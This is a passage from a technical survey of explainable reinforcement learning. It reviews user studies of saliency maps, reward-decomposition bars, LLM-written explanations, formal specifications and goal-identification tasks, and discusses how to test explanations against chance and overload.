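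The agents in such a comparison need to sometimes act in ways people don't expect. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rank the explanations that GPT-4 produced for *Pac-Man*. It ranked explanations written without information about the policy as most correct 40 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those based on the decision path. An agent that eats pellets and avoids ghosts does what most people would expect, which may be why the guesses did so well.

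### Hiding the name of the game

A language model may have learned about the game an agent is playing during its own training. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (August 2026), Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested whether this affects explanations of why agents fail. They collected 47 failures in *FrozenLake*, where an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and 44 in *LunarLander*. GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a prompt that included the game's documentation, for a total of 546 explanations.

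The researchers then removed the name *LunarLander* from the prompt, reversed the description of the state and collected another 132 explanations. The explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those by DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. This suggests that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on training data about the game, and that DeepSeek-R1 had relied more on the recorded flight.

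For GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, the other scores, such as helpfulness and coherence, stayed about the same or improved, so anyone who looked only at those scores would have missed the loss of correctness.

These results are tentative. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues call the differences relatively modest and say that their changes may not have fully hidden the game. GPT-5 scored all 678 explanations, including its own, which it could have favoured. One researcher reviewed the scores by hand and found them mostly reliable, but there was no second human rater.

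Removing the game's name also removes legitimate information. A person would find a crash harder to explain without knowing that the numbers describe a spacecraft, so a drop in correctness doesn't prove that a model had been reproducing memorized text.

A correct explanation of a failure may still reveal little about the agent. GPT-5 judged correctness by comparing each explanation with one written by a person, and none of the language models had access to the agent's network. In one recorded flight, the spacecraft's tilt grows from 29 to 118 degrees in the last 50 steps, and the agent is firing the main engine when the spacecraft crashes. "The spacecraft tipped over" correctly explains the crash but not why the agent fired the engine.

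A harder test would make the usual explanation false. For example, a developer could train a car in a simulator where cars must stop at green lights and go at red ones. If the car stops at a green light with nobody nearby, a language model that relies on ordinary traffic rules will have to invent a different reason.

### Evidence from the agent's network

Explanations can also use measurements of the network. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, gave language models feature attributions, which are numerical estimates of how much each feature of the state influenced the agent's action. A language model could then explain the two cars' actions differently, because the light should score higher for the first car and the pedestrian for the second.

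Belouadah and colleagues scored each explanation for soundness, meaning logical consistency, and for agreement with the attributions. They call the second measure fidelity, but it differs from the fidelity of a surrogate model. When they only prompted the language models to reason step by step, the explanations often contained errors. Larger models did better when they repeatedly criticized and rewrote their explanations, with average gains of 23 per cent in soundness and 17 per cent in agreement. Smaller models gained more from additional training, improving by 58 per cent in soundness and 52 per cent in agreement.

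Even when a language model is given evidence about the agent, its explanation may not follow that evidence, so a developer has to compare the two. Belouadah and colleagues found that a language model could do much of this comparison, since its scores agreed closely with those of human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But neither the people nor the language model could tell from the text whether the attributions were right. Checking that requires the kind of tests that Atrey and colleagues and Huber and colleagues applied to saliency maps.

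Language models may be more dependable when they describe what an agent does than when they explain why. In *SySLLM* (2025), experts found no significant hallucinations in written summaries of agents' behaviour, and people identified agents from the summaries at least as well as from clips. In a later version, *From Actions to Words*, 75.5 per cent of participants preferred the written summaries. A developer can check a claim such as "this agent explores before collecting anything" against recordings, but needs an experiment to test a claim about the agent's reasons.

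### When a language model explains itself

Developers train some language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning can still omit what determined the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests for this by cutting the reasoning short or replacing it with neutral filler. If the final decision stays the same, it probably did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

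Measurements of faithfulness have produced mixed results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way give significantly more faithful reasoning than other language models but are still sometimes unfaithful. It adds that different evaluation methods can lead to contradictory conclusions. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), rewarding correct answers improves faithfulness only up to a point. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), small models rewarded only for their answers hallucinated more often in their reasoning, even when their answers were correct.

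Developers can also reward faithfulness directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewarded two models of about 8 billion parameters each for disclosing the factors that affected their decisions. Scores on one measure of faithfulness rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on tasks outside the training set. Some effects appeared in only one model or set-up, and the researchers could not explain why.

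### When a rationale is good enough

Ehsan and colleagues chose to give up some accuracy for speed and readability. Their generator can produce a sentence while the agent is acting, and people need no knowledge of AI to understand it. Rationales can also build rapport, which may be their main purpose in a game character or a companion robot. One participant in the 2017 study described the robot that gave rationales as more like a friend, and another couldn't wait to hear what it would say next.

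They also argue that people often don't fully know the reasons for their own behaviour and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet listeners still learn something from the answer. This comparison is less convincing for an agent. People's minds work in broadly similar ways, so listeners can use their own experience to judge another person's made-up reason. That experience may be misleading for an agent that learned to play very differently.

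Rationales are safest when nobody will rely on them to predict or repair the agent. A player loses little if a frog in a game gives the wrong reason for its jump. A rationale could also teach a beginner why a move is sensible, if the game presents it as advice about the move rather than as the agent's own reason.

The risk is greatest when an agent has failed or done something unexpected. In the 2019 study, people preferred the more detailed rationales then because they wanted to find the fault or understand the robot's thinking. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales may need support from other explanations when users want more technical detail. But a passenger may need the real reason without wanting technical detail. In the car that has no penalty for hitting people, the false assurance "I braked because someone is crossing" is worse than no explanation.

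## Checking for overload

A rationale is easy to read but may have little to do with what the agent calculated. Reward decomposition displays the numbers that the agent compares when it chooses an action, but it can overload readers with more numbers than they can use, even if every number is correct.

### Why the bars multiply

With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward and adds them up:

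$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here C is the set of reward types, and Q_c(s,a) is the part of the Q-value that comes from rewards of type c. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. These are the parts for the car at the red light with a pedestrian crossing:

| Reward type | Brake | Keep speed | Keep speed minus brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting across | +6.56 | +8.10 | +1.54 |
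| Waiting | −3.44 | 0 | +3.44 |
| Running a red light | 0 | −18.00 | −18.00 |
| Hitting someone | 0 | −9.00 | −9.00 |
| Total | +3.12 | −18.90 | −22.02 |

The trade-off is clearest in the last column. Keeping speed would gain about 5 points by getting the car across sooner, but lose 27 points in expected penalties.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has a separate neural network for each type of reward. After each move in training, every network adjusts its estimate:

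$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. All the networks use the same next action, so the parts describe a single policy. The agent chooses actions by the sum of these parts, so the bars accurately represent its preferences, but they don't show what in the image led to each estimate.

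A full chart needs one bar for every combination of action and reward type. The car has two actions and four reward types, so its chart needs eight bars. The agent that Anderson and colleagues trained had four actions and six reward types, so its chart needed 24. Each bar also had five saliency maps, which makes 120 maps for a single decision. A game with 18 actions and the same six reward types would need 108 bars.

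### A test of maps, bars and both

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* and the 2020 article report the same experiment. The researchers recruited the 124 participants at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Each of the four groups (maps, bars, both or neither) had about 30 people.

The agent controlled a tank in the middle of four quadrants and had to attack something in one of them. It gained points by damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. After a 20-minute tutorial, each participant worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and said why. They saw the agent's move and their group's explanation of it only after they had answered. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of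 the others.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who had both explanations got significantly higher marks than those who had neither (p = .005). Having only one of the explanations did not significantly improve marks.

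People seemed to learn different things from the maps and the bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the maps.

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the group with neither predicted most accurately. People with both also took longer. They ran out of time on about 4 per cent of their decisions (17 of the 27 timeouts), compared with less than 1 per cent for everyone else.

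### How the same people could describe better and predict worse

Participants summed up 14 decisions in each description, but each prediction was about a single move on a new map. They had to predict the move before they saw its explanation, so they could only apply what they remembered from earlier explanations.

Decision 6 shows how a good general description can lead to a bad prediction. The agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen no explanations correctly chose that enemy because its health was lowest. A participant who had seen both explanations considered the agent's own health, then which objects were friends, then a rule that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points), and chose the wrong target. That rule would have earned marks in the final description, because the agent usually preferred healthy targets. This participant had more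 to think about, but had also learned a rule that failed here.

The bars also drew attention away from the map. Anderson and colleagues classified the reasons people gave for their predictions. People who saw only the bars cited the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 answers, compared with 11.6 for people who saw no explanation. Those who saw bars, with or without maps, often tried to guess the next chart and worked out the agent's move from that.

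Reward bars sometimes helped participants predict what the agent would do. The agent earned nothing for attacking enemy tanks, and it ignored them unless there was no other enemy, but many participants expected it to rescue a friend from a tank. At all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, the two groups with reward bars predicted more accurately than the other two.

The three bad decisions are weak evidence of overload by themselves. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. The researchers report no significance test for these decisions and write that pooling all 14 would have cancelled out the differences. The timeouts and the workload ratings are better evidence.

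### Time and effort

The first version of the study also claimed that the two explanations together took longer than the sum of their parts. The researchers estimated how long the combined group should have needed by adding the extra time for each explanation to the time that people took with neither:

$$T_{\text{expected}} = T_{\text{neither}} + (T_{\text{maps}} - T_{\text{neither}}) + (T_{\text{bars}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

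The combined group exceeded this estimate at every decision. But according to the 2020 article, the two groups saw different maps. People who saw only maps had one row of them, while people who saw both explanations had four.

Suppose people take three minutes with neither explanation, four with one row of maps and five with bars. The formula gives six minutes for both. If each of the four rows adds a minute, the estimate rises to nine. A group that took seven minutes would exceed the first estimate but not the second. The extra time in the experiment may therefore have come from the extra maps rather than from difficulty combining maps with bars. A developer would remove maps if there were too many, but would link the two displays more clearly if people had trouble combining them.

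Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success. Those who had seen reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who had seen only maps (p = .007, a moderate difference). The combined group also reported more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would add up to, although the extra maps could also explain this.

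Some effort is worthwhile. Anderson and colleagues distinguish the effort a problem requires, the effort of learning from an explanation, and effort wasted on things like searching for the relevant part. Only the wasted effort is plainly bad. A high workload score doesn't show which kind a person experienced, so a tester has to compare the score with what the person learned.

### Rules written in logic

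Some developers explain or constrain an agent with formal specifications, which are rules in a mathematical language. One such language is signal temporal logic. As *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains, it adds operators for time, such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A rule for the car might be

$$\Box_{[0,10]}(d > 2)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0,10]}(\text{across})$$

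where d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres. The first half requires the car to stay more than two metres from her for the next ten seconds. The second half requires it to get across at some point in that time. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that such expressions suit interpretable models because they are easy to turn into ordinary language.

Translating the rule is easier than checking it. A car that obeys this rule can still run the red light, because the rule doesn't mention the light. To notice this, a reader has to search for behaviour that the rule permits but the designers would not want.

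Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can do this. They showed 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether it allowed blue to lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person checked 30 specifications, which appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

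Participants averaged 45 per cent accuracy. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so somebody who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants usually recognized valid specifications but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

Participants preferred the English text, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The complexity of the specification had no significant effect either, but the longest specification had only 49 symbols, and the rules for a real robot would usually be much longer.

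People who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications, scored somewhat higher. But the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were equally confident in their right and wrong answers, while the others were slightly more confident when they were right.

The participants were new to the task, and the game was much simpler than most real applications, so Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures to working robots. Their review of earlier research gives a stronger reason for doubt. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such specifications interpretable, and none of them had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

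### The same policy in four formats

Readability is easier to study when every version of an explanation contains the same information. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 participants the same policy for driving on a motorway, each in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program.

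Participants first watched the car drive for a minute. They then predicted its next few actions in four short videos and rated their confidence. Afterwards, they answered the same questions with the explanation in front of them. The researchers scored the improvement as

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

where a stands for after the explanation and b for before it. δ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 would gain 1.4 points on that question. The formula penalizes an explanation that makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

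The researchers estimated that the tree raised this score by 2.5 points more than the simplified text did, and that the program raised it by 1.4 points more. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either. They found the program the hardest to use, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task. A developer who chose a format from these ratings would have picked the simplified text over two formats that better helped people predict the car's behavior.

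A tree helped here but made no difference to Siu and colleagues' participants, who had a different task. A person can predict what a car will do in one situation by following one path through the tree, but to confirm that a specification is safe, they have to consider every plan it allows, with or without a tree. The driving policy's tree was also only three levels deep, so the result isn't evidence that people could use a tree with thousands of nodes.

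### Trusting what nobody can follow

Overloaded readers may complain or give up, as some of these participants did. They may also accept the explanation anyway, which is more dangerous because the developer hears no complaint.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) studied both understanding and trust in 286 people. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. Some saw no explanation for the suggestions, and the others saw one of seven kinds, including decision trees, counterfactuals, similar past cases, and a table of each answer's probability. In the main part of the study, the assistant was wrong on five of 14 questions, and its explanations supported the wrong answers.

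The researchers used a 30-item questionnaire to measure how well people felt they understood the assistant. People who saw probabilities scored 145 on average, significantly lower than those who saw any other kind of explanation. People who saw counterfactuals scored highest, at 177, and those who saw no explanation scored 158.

People found the probabilities hard to understand, but this did not noticeably lower their trust or make them more cautious. The average trust score was 61.3 with probabilities and 63.1 with no explanation, and no two conditions differed significantly. The type of explanation also made no significant difference to how often people followed the assistant's advice, how many questions they got right or how long they took. With about 36 people per condition, the study could have missed small effects.

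People's sense of how well they understand is also a poor guide to how well they perform. Across all participants, the questionnaire score correlated with trust at 0.56 but with the number of correct answers at only 0.15.

One other condition in the study also used percentages, but presented them in a sentence as the share of experts who had chosen each answer. People rated this version as significantly easier to understand than the table. The wording gives the numbers a familiar meaning, but it could also lead people to trust them more than they should. A network's probability of 80 per cent does not mean that eight in ten experts would agree, and Silva and colleagues note that such scores can change a lot after a small change in the input.

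Researchers wrote these explanations by hand for an assistant that did not exist, so the study can't show how people would react to a reinforcement-learning agent's Q-values. Q-values carry the same risk, though. A Q-value of −18.90 looks precise, but the second decimal place is meaningless if the agent has badly misjudged the chance of a collision.

### Four measurements to take together

A developer can begin with comprehension questions that have known answers. For the car's eight bars, these might be:

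- Which action will the car choose?
- Which penalty counts most against keeping speed?
- Would the car still brake if there were no penalty for running a red light?
- Would it still brake if there were no penalty for hitting anyone either?

The first two questions only require people to read the chart. For the third, they have to take 18 points off the cost of keeping speed. That leaves the value of keeping speed at −0.9, so the car still brakes. Removing both penalties raises the value to 8.1, and the car drives on. Someone who answers the first two questions correctly but fails the others can read the explanation but can't use it.

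If the task is to approve or reject something, about half of the test cases should be faulty. The developer should report accuracy separately for sound and faulty cases, because a person who approves everything will get every sound case right. Asking people how confident they are in each answer also helps. If they are as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, they won't know when to ask for help.

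The second measurement is how long users take to decide, under a time limit that matches the real job. Anderson and colleagues allowed eight minutes for most decisions, which might suit a developer but would be useless for testing an explanation meant for a driver. A short time isn't necessarily good, because users may decide quickly by ignoring a difficult explanation.

The third is a workload questionnaire such as the NASA index. Some participants should do the task with no explanation, so that the developer can separate the demands of the task from those of the explanation. People usually fill in the questionnaire once, at the end, so it won't show which decision overloaded them. The record of times and timeouts can help identify that decision.

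Finally, the developer should measure accuracy as information is added or removed, giving each version to a different group. The results might look like these invented figures:

| What people see | Correct predictions | Typical time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% | 15 seconds | 0% |
| The two largest differences between actions | 75% | 25 seconds | 1% |
| All eight bars | 78% | 45 seconds | 4% |
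| All eight bars and saliency maps | 68% | 80 seconds | 12% |

Here the maps make people slower and less accurate, the clearest sign of overload. The choice between the second and third versions depends on whether three more correct answers in 100 are worth 20 more seconds. With only 100 answers per version, that difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

These figures count a timeout as a wrong answer. If the developer excluded timeouts, the last version would score 77 per cent and the second 76, so the most overwhelming explanation would appear slightly better than one of the simplest.

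Results can also vary between decisions. At four of the 14 decisions in the tank game, at least three-quarters of the people given no explanation predicted correctly. An explanation could help only a little there and could hinder people, which is one argument for showing detail only when users ask for it.

### Experts who need the detail

A developer might reasonably object that these tests favour short explanations, when some readers need the full version. In the tank game, for example, the agent expected large penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while making occasional random moves, some of which hit friends, and its estimates still included those accidents after the random moves stopped. Only eight participants noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. A one-sentence summary of the agent's strategy would probably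 have hidden it.

Experience also changes which format works best. The more computer science experience Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants had, the better the tree and the program did compared with the text. Only 46 of the 231 reported any such experience, and they rated it themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Formal rules also help specialists because a computer can check them even when a person can't. Bastani and colleagues used such a check to prove that their repaired *Pong* tree would never lose.

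But being good at writing rules may not make someone good at finding faults in them. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand, and suggest that training in auditing might help more than further training in logic. They also propose showing people examples of the behaviour a specification allows, and asking them to choose the valid specification from several instead of approving a single one. A developer who gives experts a dense explanation should test them on faulty cases too, since experts may be the least likely to say they are confused.

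## Testing explanations with users

Most researchers who propose an explanation method never show its explanations to a user. In the surveys by Milani and colleagues and by Saulières, only about a quarter of the papers included a user study. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of Milani's survey found no improvement, with user studies in 16 of 74 papers.

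Researchers who consult users often ask only for their opinions. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that self-reported measures, such as ratings of confidence or understanding, can't show whether an explanation works. They call for objective measures, which test what people can do with an explanation and score the result against a known answer.

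To run such a test, a developer has to choose the users, the task, the comparison and the measures, preferably in that order, because a task that suits an engineer may make no sense to a passenger, and whether a comparison is fair can depend on the task.

### Which users

Participants should have the same knowledge as the intended users and about as much time. Researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to find. Towers and colleagues present their experiment as a simulation of debugging, but they recruited 100 members of the public through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and required only a high-school education. Their results are better evidence about ordinary users than about engineers.

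Participants' age, gender, education and experience of AI and of the game together accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in their accuracy, but the researchers concluded that none of these characteristics predicted performance. With only 100 participants, some of that 22 per cent would arise by chance.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), which is separate from Huber's benchmark of saliency maps, gives weak evidence that expertise matters. Participants watched clips of agents playing *Ms. Pac-Man* and chose the better agent in each of three pairs. Among those who had taken an AI course or done AI research, people who saw saliency maps on the clips got an average of 2.5 pairs right, compared with 1.6 for people who saw the same clips without maps. Each average comes from only four or five people, which is too few to draw conclusions about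 experts, but the difference is a reason to test them separately.

### What each task can reveal

The table applies five common tasks to the car at the junction.

| Task | Example | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Will the car brake here? | Whether people can anticipate single decisions | People may guess the answer easily, and it says little about long-term aims |
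| Identifying the goal | Which rewards did the designers give this car? | Whether people understand what the agent is working towards | Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards |
| Choosing between agents | Which of two cars would you send past a school? | Whether people trust the right agent | The answer also depends on knowledge of the task |
| Finding a planted fault | Which of two cars can't see pedestrians? | Whether the explanation exposes a known defect | Success with one fault may not carry over to others |
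| Working alongside the agent | When should the driver take over? | Whether the explanation improves results in use | A team may do well without the explanation |

Having users predict the agent's next action is the simplest test to set up. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) used it to test saliency maps that highlight whole objects, though Huber and colleagues read the results as showing no clear advantage for the maps. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal. A developer who understood each action separately could still miss the agent's plan.

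A test of sub-goals would fall between the two extremes. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of a small game in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons, and a sub-goal might be to cross the nearest bridge. But they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers might have to label each situation by hand.

A test can't fairly measure how well an explanation works if the explanation contains the answer. A user told "I am about to brake" could predict the agent's next action perfectly without learning anything about how it makes decisions. One solution is to remove the explanation before the test. In the user study for *RACCER*, participants studied ten of an agent's decisions with counterfactuals, then predicted its actions in ten other states without counterfactuals. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted correctly 76 per cent of the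 time, compared with 71 per cent for those who had seen counterfactuals from an earlier method.

The same participants then chose between two agents. One took long routes to keep costs down, and the other chopped through walls to finish quickly. The RACCER group picked the right agent for a given priority 53 per cent of the time, and the other group 59 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference was not significant, so the group that was better at predicting actions was no better at choosing an agent.

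*GANterfactual-RL* reports a similar result and a likely reason for it. One of its *Ms. Pac-Man* agents avoided ghosts, survived for about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points. Another survived for only about 708 steps but scored 2,036 points, because eating ghosts after a power pill earns large rewards. People often assume that an agent that lives longer will score more. Someone could correctly see that the first agent avoids ghosts, then wrongly choose it to earn points. A wrong choice may therefore come from misunderstanding the game rather than the agent.

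The right answer is clearer when researchers have planted a fault in the agent. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), by Greydanus and colleagues, trained agents to rely on added pixels and also tested whether people could spot such an agent. The participants were 31 students, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They watched videos of two *Breakout* agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. Before seeing the maps, 67.7 per cent thought the faulty agent relied mainly on the ball. Afterwards, the same percentage identified the added pixels. However, everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may have helped. A comparison group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown whether it did.

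*GANterfactual-RL* also points out that people can pass such tests without understanding the agent's strategy. In an earlier study, people had to identify a *Space Invaders* agent that couldn't see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. They could do this just by noticing that the agent's counterfactual images changed other objects but not the cannon.

Working alongside an agent is the closest of the five tasks to everyday use. Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring what the person and the agent achieve together, how long they take and how often they get in each other's way. In their example, a soldier and a villager who always stay together are safe, but the villager can't farm. If the soldier explains that it is crossing a bridge to meet a skeleton, the villager can move closer and keep farming. The pair may do well simply because the agent is good, so a comparison group needs to work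 with the same agent without explanations.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents that differed in what earned them reward:

- eating dots (1 point each)
- eating power pills and ghosts (1 point each)
- surviving (half a point per step)
- losing a life (minus half a point for each step alive, so that the agent tried to die quickly).

For each question, participants saw a moment from a game and an explanation of one agent's decision. They then chose the agent's goal from a list of four. Everyone answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation, in random order, for a total of 16. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of answers right on average.

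| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training clip (Dataset Similarity Explanation) | A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast (TRD Summarisation) | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects in each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Action description (Optimal Action Description) | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
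| Saliency map (SARFA) | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The two forward-looking explanations did best, which makes sense for a question about long-term aims. But Towers had helped to develop every method except the saliency method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Accuracy varied widely between goals. With training clips, people recognized the agent that ate power pills and ghosts 69.3 per cent of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5 per cent. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the power-pill agent in 46 answers and recognized it in 41. An agent on its way to a power pill also eats dots, which may be why the two looked alike.

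Reward forecasts scored 50.5 per cent for the agent that tried to die and close to 25 per cent for the rest. Only that agent's forecasts included negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus signs without understanding anything else.

People given action descriptions answered correctly 46.5 per cent of the time for the surviving agent and close to 25 per cent for the others. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, or 36 per cent. Someone who chose it that often without reading anything would be right 36 per cent of the time for the surviving agent, so the preference for that answer could account for about half of the apparent advantage.

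With saliency maps, users' most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from the ones neural networks use. That may be true, but random guessing would also make the most common answer wrong for all four agents about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴). The clearest sign of a real misunderstanding is that in 37 of 100 answers about the agent that tried to die, users said it was eating dots.

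### What guessing would produce

The chance that a guesser gets at least k of n questions right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

where p is the chance of guessing one question correctly. With four questions and four possible goals, a guesser has a 31.6 per cent chance of getting all of them wrong (0.75⁴), and so a 68.4 per cent chance of getting at least one right. The chance of exactly three is 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75, or 4.7 per cent, and the chance of all four is 0.4 per cent. About 5 guessers in 100 would therefore get three or more.

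These are the numbers of participants, out of 100, who reached each score:

| Explanation | At least one right | Three or more right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (expected) | 68 | 5 |
| Training clip | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 87 | 9 |
| Action description | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency map | 67 | 5 |

The saliency results are almost exactly what guessing would produce, and the results for action descriptions are not clearly better. Only the training clips helped many people answer most of the questions correctly.

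How well the reward forecasts appear to work depends heavily on the choice of statistic. With this explanation, 87 per cent of users identified at least one agent's goal, but about 68 per cent would have done so by guessing. Only 9 people identified three or more goals, and if everyone had guessed, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of at least 9 people doing so. These results are consistent with many people recognizing the agent with negative rewards and guessing the others.

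Towers and colleagues write that only one of the four explanations beat guessing for the tested goals. That is a fair summary when each goal is considered separately. Overall, though, people correctly answered 140 of the 400 questions about reward forecasts, whereas guessing would yield about 100, give or take 9. The forecasts did give people some information, but mostly about one agent.

### Which comparison

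Beating chance is a low standard for an explanation, because people bring their own assumptions to a task and may do better or worse than chance without one. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a no-explanation group in every study. Anderson and colleagues needed such a group to find that people with both saliency maps and reward bars sometimes made worse predictions than people with neither.

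Towers and colleagues report no such group. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action can sometimes serve instead, so the action descriptions can be used as a rough baseline. The training clips scored 24 points higher than the descriptions, the reward forecasts scored 6 points higher, and the saliency maps scored 6 points lower. It would also be useful to compare the training clips with ordinary clips of the agent playing. If the ordinary clips worked equally well, there would be little reason to search the agent's training for similar moments.

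When an explanation has two parts, four groups can separate their effects. Huber and colleagues showed 133 people clips of *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS with its diversity rule. Half of the participants in each case also saw saliency maps. They picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. These were the average scores:

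| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Better clips helped significantly with or without the maps, but adding maps did not significantly help with either kind of clip. When people had to choose the better agent, choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS raised their accuracy from 54 to 70 per cent without maps. With maps, the rise from 65 to 71 per cent was not significant.

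The maps may have helped people describe in writing how an agent used the objects. Written descriptions scored 2.13 on average with HIGHLIGHTS clips and maps and 1.50 with the clips alone, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. In a short version of the paper, Huber and colleagues suggest that maps are hard to follow in a moving video. They also quote a participant who couldn't tell whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or concentrate on a small area.

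In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) repeated the design with reward bars instead of saliency maps. They kept 127 participants for a motorway driving task and 159 for *Ms. Pac-Man*. Participants saw pairs of rewards, such as high speed and driving in the right-hand lane, and said whether the agent valued one more or valued both equally.

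Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both tasks, whereas HIGHLIGHTS helped only in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and only when people had no bars. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a fairly small difference. People judged this agent correctly 55 per cent of the time with both HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44 per cent with bars for random states, 26 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18 per cent with random clips alone.

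The comparison was imperfect because people with bars saw still images and people without them saw videos. The task also suited the bars, which show how much of each reward the agent expects. Participants answered questions about nearly the same thing, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the match may have been too close. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers chose the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the quantities the bars show.

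### Scores from different tasks

*GANterfactual-RL* compares its results with those of the other two studies. Participants achieved 37 per cent of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50 per cent with its own counterfactuals and 60 per cent with reward bars. These figures come from different tasks, so they are not a ranking of the three explanations.

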